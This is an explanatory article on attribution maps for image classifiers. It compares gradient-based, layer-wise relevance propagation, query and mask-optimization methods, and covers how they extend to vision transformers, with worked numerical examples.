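# Image attribution by modified backpropagation, repeated queries and mask optimization

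## What an attribution map is and three ways to compute one

An image classifier assigns a picture a label, such as "goldfish" or "truck". Attribution means finding which parts of a picture are responsible for one of the classifier's outputs. An attribution method returns an attribution map, an array the size of the image that scores each pixel or region by its contribution to that output. Many papers call this a saliency map, and most display it as a coloured heatmap over the picture.

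In a typical case from *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a standard network that wrongly detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. Their map for the output "cow" was strongest on a black sheep, so they suspected that the training pictures contained few black sheep.

### Inside an image classifier

These classifiers are neural networks. Abhishek and Kamath (2022) point out in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* that a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, enters the network as more than 150,000 numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The best-known of these functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative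 ones into zero. The attribution method works on the network after training has fixed the weights.

The last layer gives one number per class, the class score (also known as the logit). The softmax function converts the scores $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The probability of a class therefore depends on the scores of all the others. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.73. Lowering the other score to 0 raises that probability to 0.88, although the class's own score has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the class score when they generated images to maximise a single output. Maximising the probability gave less distinct images. Methods that work backward from the output also mostly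 start at the class score, while several methods that alter the image record the probability.

A forward pass runs an image through the network from pixels to class scores. A backward pass starts at one class score and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the input, which gives the derivative of that score with respect to every input number. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise.

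A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter's responses form a grid called a feature map. Later layers have coarser grids and respond to larger structures. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image gives 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds information about the patch's position. It also adds one extra token, the class token, which starts with no image content. In each self-attention layer, every token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match each other. The classification layer takes the final state of the class token as its input.

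In a convolutional layer, information passes only between neighbouring positions, whereas in a vision transformer any patch can affect any other from the first layer on. Some later transformers restrict attention to local windows, and others replace the softmax in the attention step with a linear formula that needs less computation. Transformers now dominate computer vision, according to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), but most of the evidence on attribution methods still comes from convolutional networks.

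### The gradient map and gradient times input

Simonyan and colleagues proposed the simplest map for such networks. Close to a given image $x_0$, the class score behaves approximately like a linear function:

$$S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

One backward pass gives $w$. The gradient map assigns each pixel the largest absolute value of the derivative across the three colour channels. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot.

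A pixel's gradient does not necessarily show how responsible the pixel is for the score, as Fong and Vedaldi (2017) showed with a linear classifier in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with three pixels and weights $w = (3, 1, -2)$. The gradient is $(3, 1, -2)$ for every image, so it describes the classifier and carries no information about the image.

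Gradient times input repairs this by multiplying each derivative by the value of its pixel:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

For the image $x = (0, 1, 1)$ the linear classifier now yields the map $(0, 1, -2)$, and for $x = (1, 0, 0)$ it yields $(3, 0, 0)$. The maps differ, and the entries of each add up to the classifier's score for that image, −1 for the first and 3 for the second.

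Fong and Vedaldi reached the formula by way of a mask, an array of values from 0 to 1 over the image in which 1 keeps a pixel and 0 removes it. Multiply the image by a mask $m$, pixel by pixel, and measure how quickly the output changes as the mask starts to dip below 1. The derivative of $f(m \odot x)$ with respect to $m$, at the point where every mask value is 1, is $\nabla f(x) \odot x$, which is gradient times input. (The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel.)

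The gradient and gradient times input can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient ranks the second investment far higher because an extra dollar there adds \$10 to the final capital, compared with \$1.05 in the first, so it is useful for deciding where to invest more. Gradient times input is useful for explaining where the final \$115,000 came from, and it attributes \$105,000 to the first investment and \$10,000 to the second.

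In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image because different images activate different ReLUs. Fong and Vedaldi think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and they blame it for the diffuse look of gradient maps, which often have strong values in empty-looking parts of a picture. Gradient times input always gives a pixel with the value zero a score of zero, however much the network depends on that pixel. Many pipelines first subtract the average colour of the training images, so the colour that always scores zero is often a mid-grey.

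### Grad-CAM, the usual baseline

Grad-CAM avoids the noisy pixel level altogether. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that this layer offers the best compromise between recognising parts of objects and retaining their positions. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, with $Z$ positions, and let $y^c$ be the class score. The method first averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, then adds up the maps with those weights:

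$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU sets negative values to zero, since they probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the target object. Computing a map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 values for the networks they used, and has to be enlarged to fit over the image.

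To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, users put the patch tokens of a late layer back into their grid and treat each component of the token vectors as a feature map. In the original vision transformer, they can't use the patch tokens that leave the last block, because only the class token feeds the output, so those patch tokens have no effect on the class score and their gradient is zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use the tokens that enter the last block in their benchmark. They conclude that Grad-CAM needs little compute and remains a generally reliable default for transformers, except for those with linear attention, where the highest point of its map tends to miss the object.

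Two papers with the same lead author disagree about the cause of that failure. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the lack of a final grid of features in EfficientViT, a transformer with linear attention. The benchmark team found a 7 by 7 grid there, the same size as in Swin, a windowed transformer on which Grad-CAM works. Activity on EfficientViT's grid varied only about half as much from place to place (a coefficient of variation of 0.29, against 0.56 for Swin). That measurement covers just 20 images, but it rules out the missing grid, and the low variation in activity is the more plausible explanation.

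### Three families of methods

The maps so far all use the true gradient. Modified backpropagation also sends a signal back from the class score to the pixels, but it changes the rules for computing that signal. It uses the network's weights and the values that the units produced in one forward pass. In an important group of these methods, the signal is called relevance. The relevance at the output equals the class score, each layer divides what it receives among the units of the layer below, and the shares at the pixels should still add up to the class score. Nishankar and colleagues stress this property in the *HiLRP* paper because it means each pixel score can be read as a portion of the class score. However, someone has to work out a suitable rule for every type of operation in the network. Most of these maps give positive scores to pixels that raised the class score and negative scores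 to pixels that lowered it, though some rules allow only positive scores.

A query method runs the network repeatedly on altered copies of the image and combines the outputs by a fixed formula, without using the network's internal values. RISE, the method behind the sheep example, hides random parts of the image, records the class probability for each copy, and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. Anyone who can submit images and read the outputs can use it, even if the network's weights are secret. But it usually needs thousands of masks, each requiring a forward pass, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026). *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports runs with 4,000 masks.

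Mask optimization searches for a single mask instead of averaging many. In Fong and Vedaldi's version, the computer blurs the image wherever the mask is low, runs the network on the result, and uses a backward pass to work out how each mask value should change. It then adjusts the mask and repeats. The goal can be deletion, finding the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the class score, or preservation, finding the smallest region that keeps the score. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) used 1,600 steps for each of six mask sizes, or 9,600 in all, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass. Its method pushes the mask values toward 0 or 1, so the result is a region with a fairly clear edge.

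| Family | Access needed | Network passes per map | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified backpropagation | Internals: weights, unit values and a rule for each type of operation | About one forward and one backward | Signed pixel scores |
| Query methods | Outputs only, in most cases | Hundreds to thousands, forward only | Averaged heatmap |
| Mask optimization | Gradients of the output with respect to the image | Hundreds to about ten thousand, forward and backward | Near-binary region |

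The three families overlap. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, so it both queries the network repeatedly and needs gradients. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) describe it alongside a query method and add that it could equally count as a gradient method. Mask optimization also queries the network repeatedly, using each result to choose the next query. If the search starts with every pixel kept and removes pixels by setting them to zero, the gradient at its first step is gradient times input, one of the simpler maps.

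Surveys group these methods differently. Abhishek and Kamath reasonably class both RISE and mask optimization as "perturbation-based" because they alter the image. In practice, though, the usual mask search requires access to gradients and RISE does not.

### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

A photograph's label names what it shows and a hand-drawn box marks where the object is, but neither identifies the pixels the network used. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If a network relies partly on the road to classify the image as "car", a good map should mark the road, but comparing the map with the box around the car will count that as an error.

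Samek and Müller describe a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image recognition competition that classified boats by the water around them, trains by the rails, and horses by a copyright watermark on many horse pictures. Organisers and participants overlooked the watermark for years. An accurate map for one of those pictures has its highest point on the watermark. It would therefore fail the pointing game, a common test that counts a hit only when the highest point falls on the labelled object.

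A map may therefore look strange because the network used something strange or because the attribution method went wrong, and Ancona and colleagues note that the two are hard to tell apart. They also warn that people who judge maps by eye will favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that reflect the network more closely.

Even full knowledge of the network would not always settle how much credit each pixel deserves. Suppose a class score is the product of two pixel values, both equal to 1. Removing either pixel takes the class score from 1 to 0, so each pixel seems to deserve a score of 1, but those scores add up to 2. One number per pixel cannot express that the pixels matter only together. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this result for five methods, including gradient times input and the removal of one pixel at a time. Their scores correctly predict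 the effect of removing every set of pixels only if the model behaves linearly, and in that case all five methods give the same map.

Artificial images partly solve this problem, because their makers can control which features decide the label. *HiLRP* mentions two such collections, FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI, but adds that they mainly serve convolutional models. For ordinary photographs, researchers rely on indirect tests. They remove the highest-scoring pixels and record how the output changes, use the pointing game, or replace the network's learned weights with random ones and check that the map changes too. These tests often give conflicting results, so the choice of test can determine which method ranks highest.

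## Changing the rules of the backward pass

Standard backpropagation applies the chain rule at every layer to compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. Modified backpropagation replaces the chain rule with another rule at some layers, and the earliest methods of this kind changed only the rule for ReLUs.

### Going back through a ReLU

Two numbers matter at each ReLU: the value that entered it in the forward pass and the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. The true gradient blocks the signal unless the forward value was positive. DeconvNet, from 2014, does not use the forward value at all and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided Backpropagation, from the same year, applies both conditions. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, put these rules and those of several later methods into one notation.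 For three units they work out like this:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value entering the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving from above | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Passed on by the gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Passed on by DeconvNet | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Passed on by Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A negative signal at a unit means that raising the unit's value would lower the class score. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation discard these signals at every ReLU. The linear layer below then multiplies the remaining signal by weights of both signs, which produces new negative values, and the next ReLU discards those too. RectGrad, a 2019 relative of Guided Backpropagation, is stricter and sets the lowest $q$ percent of the signal to zero. Sixt and colleagues used the recommended $q = 98$, which leaves the top 2 percent.

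Discarding negative values in the backward pass tends to produce a cleaner picture, but the values in a Guided Backpropagation map are no longer rates of change of the class score, as they are in a gradient map. The maps also don't add the way gradients do. Suppose an active unit receives −1 when the backward pass starts at "cat" and 3 when it starts at "dog". For the sum of the two class scores, it receives 2. The gradient passes on −1, 3 and 2, so the third value is still the sum of the first two. Guided Backpropagation passes on 0, 3 and 2, so its map for the sum of the scores differs from the sum of its two maps.

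DeconvNet's rule never uses the forward values, so in a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, its map for a given class would be the same for every image. In real convolutional networks, the map depends on the image because of max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. The backward signal goes only to the position that supplied that value, and this position depends on the image.

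Ancona and colleagues left DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation out of their comparison because both apply only to ReLU networks. That restriction matters more now, since vision transformers mostly use smoother activation functions such as GELU. A worse problem is that Guided Backpropagation's map can stay the same when random numbers replace the last layer's weights.

### Dividing the class score among the pixels

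Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which shares out the class score as relevance from layer to layer. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, and each unit $i$ in the layer below adds up the shares it receives:

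$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The first equation expresses conservation: no relevance appears or disappears between layers.

Conservation alone does not guarantee a good explanation. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and they warn that some rules satisfy the constraints but still give poor explanations. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias receives contributions of 3 and −2, so its value is 1. If its relevance is also 1, a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives the inputs 0.6 and 0.4. These shares add up to 1, as conservation requires, but the second input gets a positive share even though it lowered the unit's value.

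The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions. Write $x_i$ for the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ for its weight and $b_j$ for the unit's bias:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

For the example unit, this gives shares of 3 and −2. They still add up to 1, and the second input's share is now correctly negative.

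Dividing by $z_j$ can produce very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight is −1.49, the contributions are 3 and −2.98, the total is 0.02, and the shares are 150 and −149. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares drop to 25 and about −24.8. They add up to only a sixth of the unit's relevance, because the constant absorbs the rest.

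Bach and colleagues also proposed a stabilizer that loses nothing to an added constant. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $z^+$ keeps the positive contributions and $z^-$ the negative ones. (The 2015 paper adds the second term instead of subtracting it and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so what later authors write as alpha 2, beta 1 is alpha 2, beta −1 in that paper.) With alpha 1 and beta 0, the example unit gives its inputs 1 and 0. With alpha 2 and beta 1, it gives them 2 and −1.

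The drawback of this stability is that the negative inputs of a unit together always receive −β times its relevance, however weak they are. If the second weight in the example were −0.01 instead of −1, alpha 2 and beta 1 would still give 2 and −1, while the basic rule would give about 1.01 and −0.01. The sign of a share is therefore informative, but the balance between positive and negative shares mostly reflects the user's choice of alpha and beta.

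A later compromise, the gamma rule, multiplies every positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ before applying the basic rule. At $\gamma = 0$ it is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the alpha 1, beta 0 rule for inputs that are never negative. The table compares all these rules on the example unit.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to absolute size | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
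| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 2 | −1.33 | 0.67 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 2.14 | −1.14 | 1 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Deriving a rule from a point of comparison

Deep Taylor Decomposition, from 2017, offers a way to derive these rules instead of choosing among them by taste. The underlying idea, already in the 2015 paper, is to find an image $x_0$ close to the original for which the class score is zero, take the gradient there, and multiply it by the difference between the two images. Bach and colleagues saw a practical problem with doing this for the whole network. The nearest such image may look identical to the original, which makes the difference uninformative, and a search along the line toward an image of another class passes through pictures unlike any natural photograph.

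Deep Taylor Decomposition applies the same expansion to one unit at a time, where a suitable point is easy to find. The example unit computes $3x_1 - x_2$, and its input is (1, 2). Its value is zero at (0, 0). The differences from there are 1 and 2, and multiplying them by the weights gives 3 and −2, the shares of the basic rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives the basic rule in general from this zero point. Another way to reach zero is to lower only the input with the positive weight. The value is then zero at (2/3, 2), the differences are 1/3 and 0, and the shares are 1 and 0, which matches the rule with alpha 1 and beta 0. Both expansions are correct, and their shares differ because they compare the input with different points.

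Alpha 1, beta 0 is also known as the z-plus rule. Deep Taylor Decomposition uses it wherever a layer's inputs cannot be negative, such as after a ReLU. It has separate rules for inputs that can take any value and for inputs with fixed limits, such as pixels, and these also produce only non-negative shares. Ancona and colleagues object that allowing only non-negative shares assumes an image contains no evidence against the class, which they found to be false on their tasks.

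Excitation Backprop, from 2018, also uses the z-plus rule. It can treat each unit's shares as probabilities because they are never negative and add up to one. In a ReLU network, z-plus LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop are therefore nearly the same computation. Their main weakness is that the maps for two different classes can be almost identical in a deep network.

A unit's weights must cancel noise in its inputs as well as detect the signal, so an input that carries mostly noise can have a large weight. PatternAttribution therefore estimates the direction of the signal from the covariance of the unit's inputs. It multiplies each weight by the matching component of that direction and uses the products in place of the weights in the backward pass.

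Users often mix rules within one network. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used networks that classify tissue images, and applied the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the final fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Two maps labeled "LRP" may therefore come from quite different calculations.

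### Why basic LRP is gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule produces the same map as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues obtain this result as a special case of a more general one.

Suppose that every unit $j$ in some layer has relevance $R_j = x_j g_j$, where $x_j$ is the unit's output and $g_j$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to that output. This is true of the class score itself, where $g = 1$. The basic rule then gives each unit in the layer below

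$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,x_j g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{x_j}{z_j}\,g_j$$

For a ReLU, $x_j / z_j$ is 1 when $z_j$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. This ratio is the ReLU's derivative, so the sum on the right is the chain rule's formula for $g_i$, and $R_i = x_i g_i$. The same step works in every layer down to the pixels.

The proof holds for networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling when $\varepsilon$ is negligible and the bias stays in the denominator $z_j$, as in the formulas of Bach and colleagues. The two maps agree even when biases are nonzero, but biases do affect conservation. If the example unit has a bias of 1 and its output is the class score, that score is 2. Gradient times input is 3 and −2, and the basic rule gives the same shares, since $3/2 \times 2 = 3$ and $-2/2 \times 2 = -2$. They add up to 1, and the bias accounts for the other 1. If the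 bias is left out of the denominator, the shares become 6 and −4. These add up to 2, as conservation requires, but they no longer match gradient times input. Both properties are guaranteed only when the network has no biases.

Sixt and colleagues therefore count the basic rule as a gradient method. It has the same drawbacks as gradient times input, including a score of zero for any pixel whose value is zero. The gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules are not equivalent to gradient times input because they treat positive and negative weights differently.

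For functions other than ReLU, the basic rule is equivalent to a backward pass that uses $f(z)/z$ instead of the derivative $f'(z)$. This works well if $f(0) = 0$, as with the hyperbolic tangent, because the ratio is then the average slope between 0 and $z$. A sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so the ratio becomes enormous when $z$ is near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus units. They suspected that this ratio was the cause, because relevance was concentrated on a few features.

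### DeepLIFT and the reference input

The basic rule implicitly compares every unit with zero. DeepLIFT, from 2017, asks the user to supply the comparison. The user picks a reference input, such as an all-zero image or a blurred copy of the picture, and runs the network on both the image and the reference. The map then explains the difference between the two class scores. In linear layers, each input receives a share in proportion to its change from the reference. At a nonlinear function $f$, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative with a ratio of finite differences:

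$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

where $\bar z$ is the value that the reference input produces at the same place.

This helps when a unit has reached a flat part of its range. For example, the function $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of zero. With a reference of $x = 0$, the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so $m = 0.5$. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and $x$ changes by 2, so DeepLIFT gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the full change in $y$.

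Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule matches epsilon-LRP when the reference is zero, the network has no biases and every nonlinear function passes through the origin. Otherwise, the two methods can give different maps.

DeepLIFT also tracks increases and decreases separately, giving each unit one multiplier, $m^+$, for contributions that raised its value and another, $m^-$, for those that lowered it. In the earlier example, with a reference of zero, the unit's inputs rose by 1 and 2. The first input raised the unit's value by 3 and receives $3m^+$. The second lowered it by 2 and receives $-2m^-$. An input that feeds several units usually has positive weights to some and negative weights to others, so the two kinds of contribution mix at every linear layer. Sixt and colleagues concluded that this mixing makes DeepLIFT sensitive to the later layers, because a version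 without it lost that sensitivity. The Rescale rule makes the two multipliers equal at a nonlinear function, while an alternative called RevealCancel allows them to differ.

However, the method can fail when a network multiplies activations together. Ancona and colleagues give the example $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The output is 1 at $x = (2, 1)$ and 0 at the reference (0, 0). Applying Rescale at the two ReLUs and the ordinary derivative at the product gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2, twice the actual change in output. Convolutional networks of the time contained few such products, but transformers have them in every layer.

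### What attention does to relevance

In a self-attention layer, three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The values are the vectors that the layer averages, and the attention weights for this average come from matching queries with keys. In matrix form, with $d$ for the length of a key:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

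The LRP rules above assume that a unit's weights are fixed and only its inputs depend on the image, but in $O = AV$ both factors depend on it. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) identifies three operations in a transformer that need their own rules.

Gradient times input doubles the total relevance at each product in the matrix multiplication of attention weights and values. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2, but the method assigns 2 to the weight and another 2 to the value.

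Layer normalization causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's components and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying the whole token by ten leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilizing constant. For any function with this property, the entries of gradient times input add up to zero, because their sum measures how the output changes when the whole input is scaled up. Relevance that passes through the true derivative of a normalization layer therefore cancels out almost completely.

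Softmax, the remaining case, outputs $1/N$ for each of its $N$ inputs when they are all zero. Part of each attention weight therefore doesn't come from any input, much as part of a linear layer's output comes from its bias.

An earlier method, conservative propagation (CP-LRP, 2022), deals with all three by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants for the image at hand. All relevance then flows through the values, and a normalization layer becomes linear. Because no relevance reaches the queries and keys, the map shows which content reached the output but not why the network attended to one patch more than another.

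AttnLRP sends relevance there too. At the product $AV$, it first uses the epsilon rule to divide an output's relevance among the terms of the sum, then splits each term's share equally between its two factors. Suppose one output is $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times (-4) = 2$, with relevance 2. The two terms receive 3 and −1. The first attention weight and the first value then get 1.5 each, and the second pair get −0.5 each, so the total is still 2. Achtibat and colleagues show that the even split follows both from a Taylor expansion and from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Shapley values are a scheme from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The even split is a reasonable convention for two factors that affect the output only in combination.

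For softmax, AttnLRP replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current input. With inputs $x_i$, outputs $s_i$ and incoming relevance $R'_i$, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Inputs of 2 and 1 give softmax outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has relevance 1 and the second has relevance 0, the first input receives $2 \times 0.27 = 0.54$ and the second receives −0.27. The second share is negative because a stronger match with the second token would have reduced the attention to the first. The shares add up to only 0.27 because the constant term of the linear approximation, which acts as a bias, absorbs the other 0.73.

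The rule also depends on any constant added to all the softmax inputs, even though this offset doesn't change the attention weights. For example, adding 10 to both inputs changes the shares to 3.23 and −2.96. Relevance in the queries and keys therefore depends partly on the offset.

AttnLRP follows CP-LRP in treating the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues add a justification by deriving the rule from an expansion around zero. For GELU, they use an identity rule, which passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged.

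### Is the lost relevance really lost?

In the *HiLRP* paper, Nishankar and colleagues measured the effect of the softmax rule on real networks. With AttnLRP's linear approximation, 29% of the relevance survived the backward pass, compared with 82% when attention weights were frozen. They conclude that AttnLRP yields a contrast-enhanced heuristic, not a decomposition of the class score, although its maps located objects better on a standard vision transformer. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applied AttnLRP's software to a DINOv3 transformer but used its CP-LRP setting, because this conserved relevance substantially better.

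Achtibat and colleagues, however, regard the relevance that a bias absorbs as preserved, because the bias can be treated as an extra unit that receives its share like any other. This accounting is consistent, but the map shows only the pixels. If 71 percent of the relevance has gone to units outside the map, the pixel scores can't be read as portions of the class score. The criticism is fair on this point, but that doesn't mean the pixels are ranked wrongly.

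The rule for attention may also matter less on images than the dispute suggests. Achtibat and colleagues found noise in the relevance of vision transformers that they did not see in language models, and they reduced it by using the gamma rule in the linear layers. When they added the gamma rule to CP-LRP, its score in a test that removes parts of the image more than doubled, to within about 2 percent of AttnLRP's.

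The choice of zero point also matters in transformers. Both AttnLRP and CP-LRP finish by multiplying by the pixel values, so a pixel with the value zero gets no relevance. The animal re-identification researchers used images with values from 0 to 1, where black pixels are zero and would get no relevance. They therefore measured relevance relative to each image's mean colour.

### DAVE

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the gradient and take it apart. They write each layer of a vision transformer as a linear operation that depends on its own input, $F(X) = L(X)X + B$. In attention, for example, $L(X)$ combines the attention weights with the learned value and output matrices. The product rule then splits the derivative into two parts:

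$$\text{derivative of } F = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{(\text{derivative of } L)\,X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

DAVE keeps the effective transformation, which is what the layer did to this input, and drops the operator variation, which describes how the operation would change if the input changed slightly.

The effective transformation and the gradient can have opposite signs, as they do for GELU at $z = -1$. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by a gate $\Phi(z)$ that rises from 0 to 1. At $z = -1$ the gate is 0.16, which is the effective transformation. The full derivative is −0.08, because a small increase in $z$ also changes the gate. Computing the effective transformation takes one ordinary forward pass and one backward pass that treats attention weights, standard deviations and gates as constants.

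That is essentially CP-LRP with the basic rule in its linear layers, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) accordingly groups the two methods together. What sets DAVE apart is how it handles the noise. AttnLRP relies on the gamma rule, whereas DAVE averages over altered copies of the image:

1. Make a copy with added noise, then flip it half of the time, rotate it by up to 20 degrees and shift it by up to a tenth of the image's width and height.
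2. Compute the effective transformation for this copy, and undo the flip, rotation and shift on the result.
3. Repeat this for 50 copies, average the results and multiply the average by the original image, pixel by pixel.

The averaging is meant to reduce a pattern of squares that often appears in raw maps from vision transformers in particular, because these networks cut every image along the same grid. The grid stays in place when the program moves the image. After the program undoes each movement, patterns tied to the grid land in different places and fade in the average, while patterns tied to the object line up.

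Wróbel and colleagues saw no further improvement in their evaluation after 50 copies, and DAVE located objects better than AttnLRP on all four standard transformers in their comparison. Averaging over 50 copies takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes instead of one of each, which makes DAVE more like a query method. The resulting map also describes the network's behaviour over a wide range of altered images. For standard models, the most heavily altered copies keep half of the original contrast and carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the noise in those copies is probably stronger than the picture. The map's entries also no longer add up to the class score, even after allowing for biases, because the averaged transformation differs from the one that produced the score.

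### A rule for every operation

Network architectures change faster than the rules for these methods. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues benchmarked attribution methods on eight networks but could report AttnLRP for only one, the original vision transformer ViT-B/16. Another was a convolutional network with no attention. The other six were newer transformers with windowed, linear or otherwise altered attention, for which AttnLRP had no published rules. AttnLRP's software would have run on these six with generic substitute rules, but the team left those results blank because a poor score could have come from the substitutes and not from AttnLRP. The plain gradient and query methods ran on all eight networks.

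A missing rule doesn't always produce an error message. The *HiLRP* paper reports that if a single normalization layer uses the true derivative instead of its special rule, the relevance of every token cancels to exactly zero, and the program still finishes normally. The paper also applied AttnLRP to five newer transformers, with ordinary gradients in place of the missing rules, and relevance either vanished deep in the network or grew several times over. The maps still looked plausible and located objects well, because a map whose entries add up to zero still has a highest point. The HiLRP software now stops if any normalization layer runs without its rule. These failures are a strong reason to check the total relevance at several layers before trusting a map of this kind.

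HiLRP itself tries to lower the cost of new architectures by writing rules for kinds of operation instead of whole designs. It uses four kinds:

- linear maps;
- products of two quantities that both depend on the image;
- normalizations and gates;
- operations that only rearrange values.

Swin, for instance, merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring tokens by joining their vectors end to end and multiplying the result by a learned matrix. Joining the vectors only rearranges their values, and the multiplication is linear, so this step needs no separate rule. With these four kinds, HiLRP covers Swin, EfficientViT, PVT and MaxViT. It only partly covers MobileViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention. State-space models, which pass information along a sequence without attention products, would need a fifth rule.

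Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP works at a finer level, that of elementary operations. Deep learning software already records every such operation in a forward pass so that it can compute gradients, and DynamicLRP attaches a relevance rule to each type of operation. Its 47 rules covered 99.92 percent of the 31,465 recorded operations in 15 architectures, including a state-space model. However, the software stores only the values required to compute gradients. For an addition it stores nothing, since the derivative is 1 whatever the inputs were, but a relevance rule requires the size of each term. DynamicLRP postpones the calculation at such points, continues down the record until it finds stored values, rebuilds the missing ones from them and completes the postponed step.

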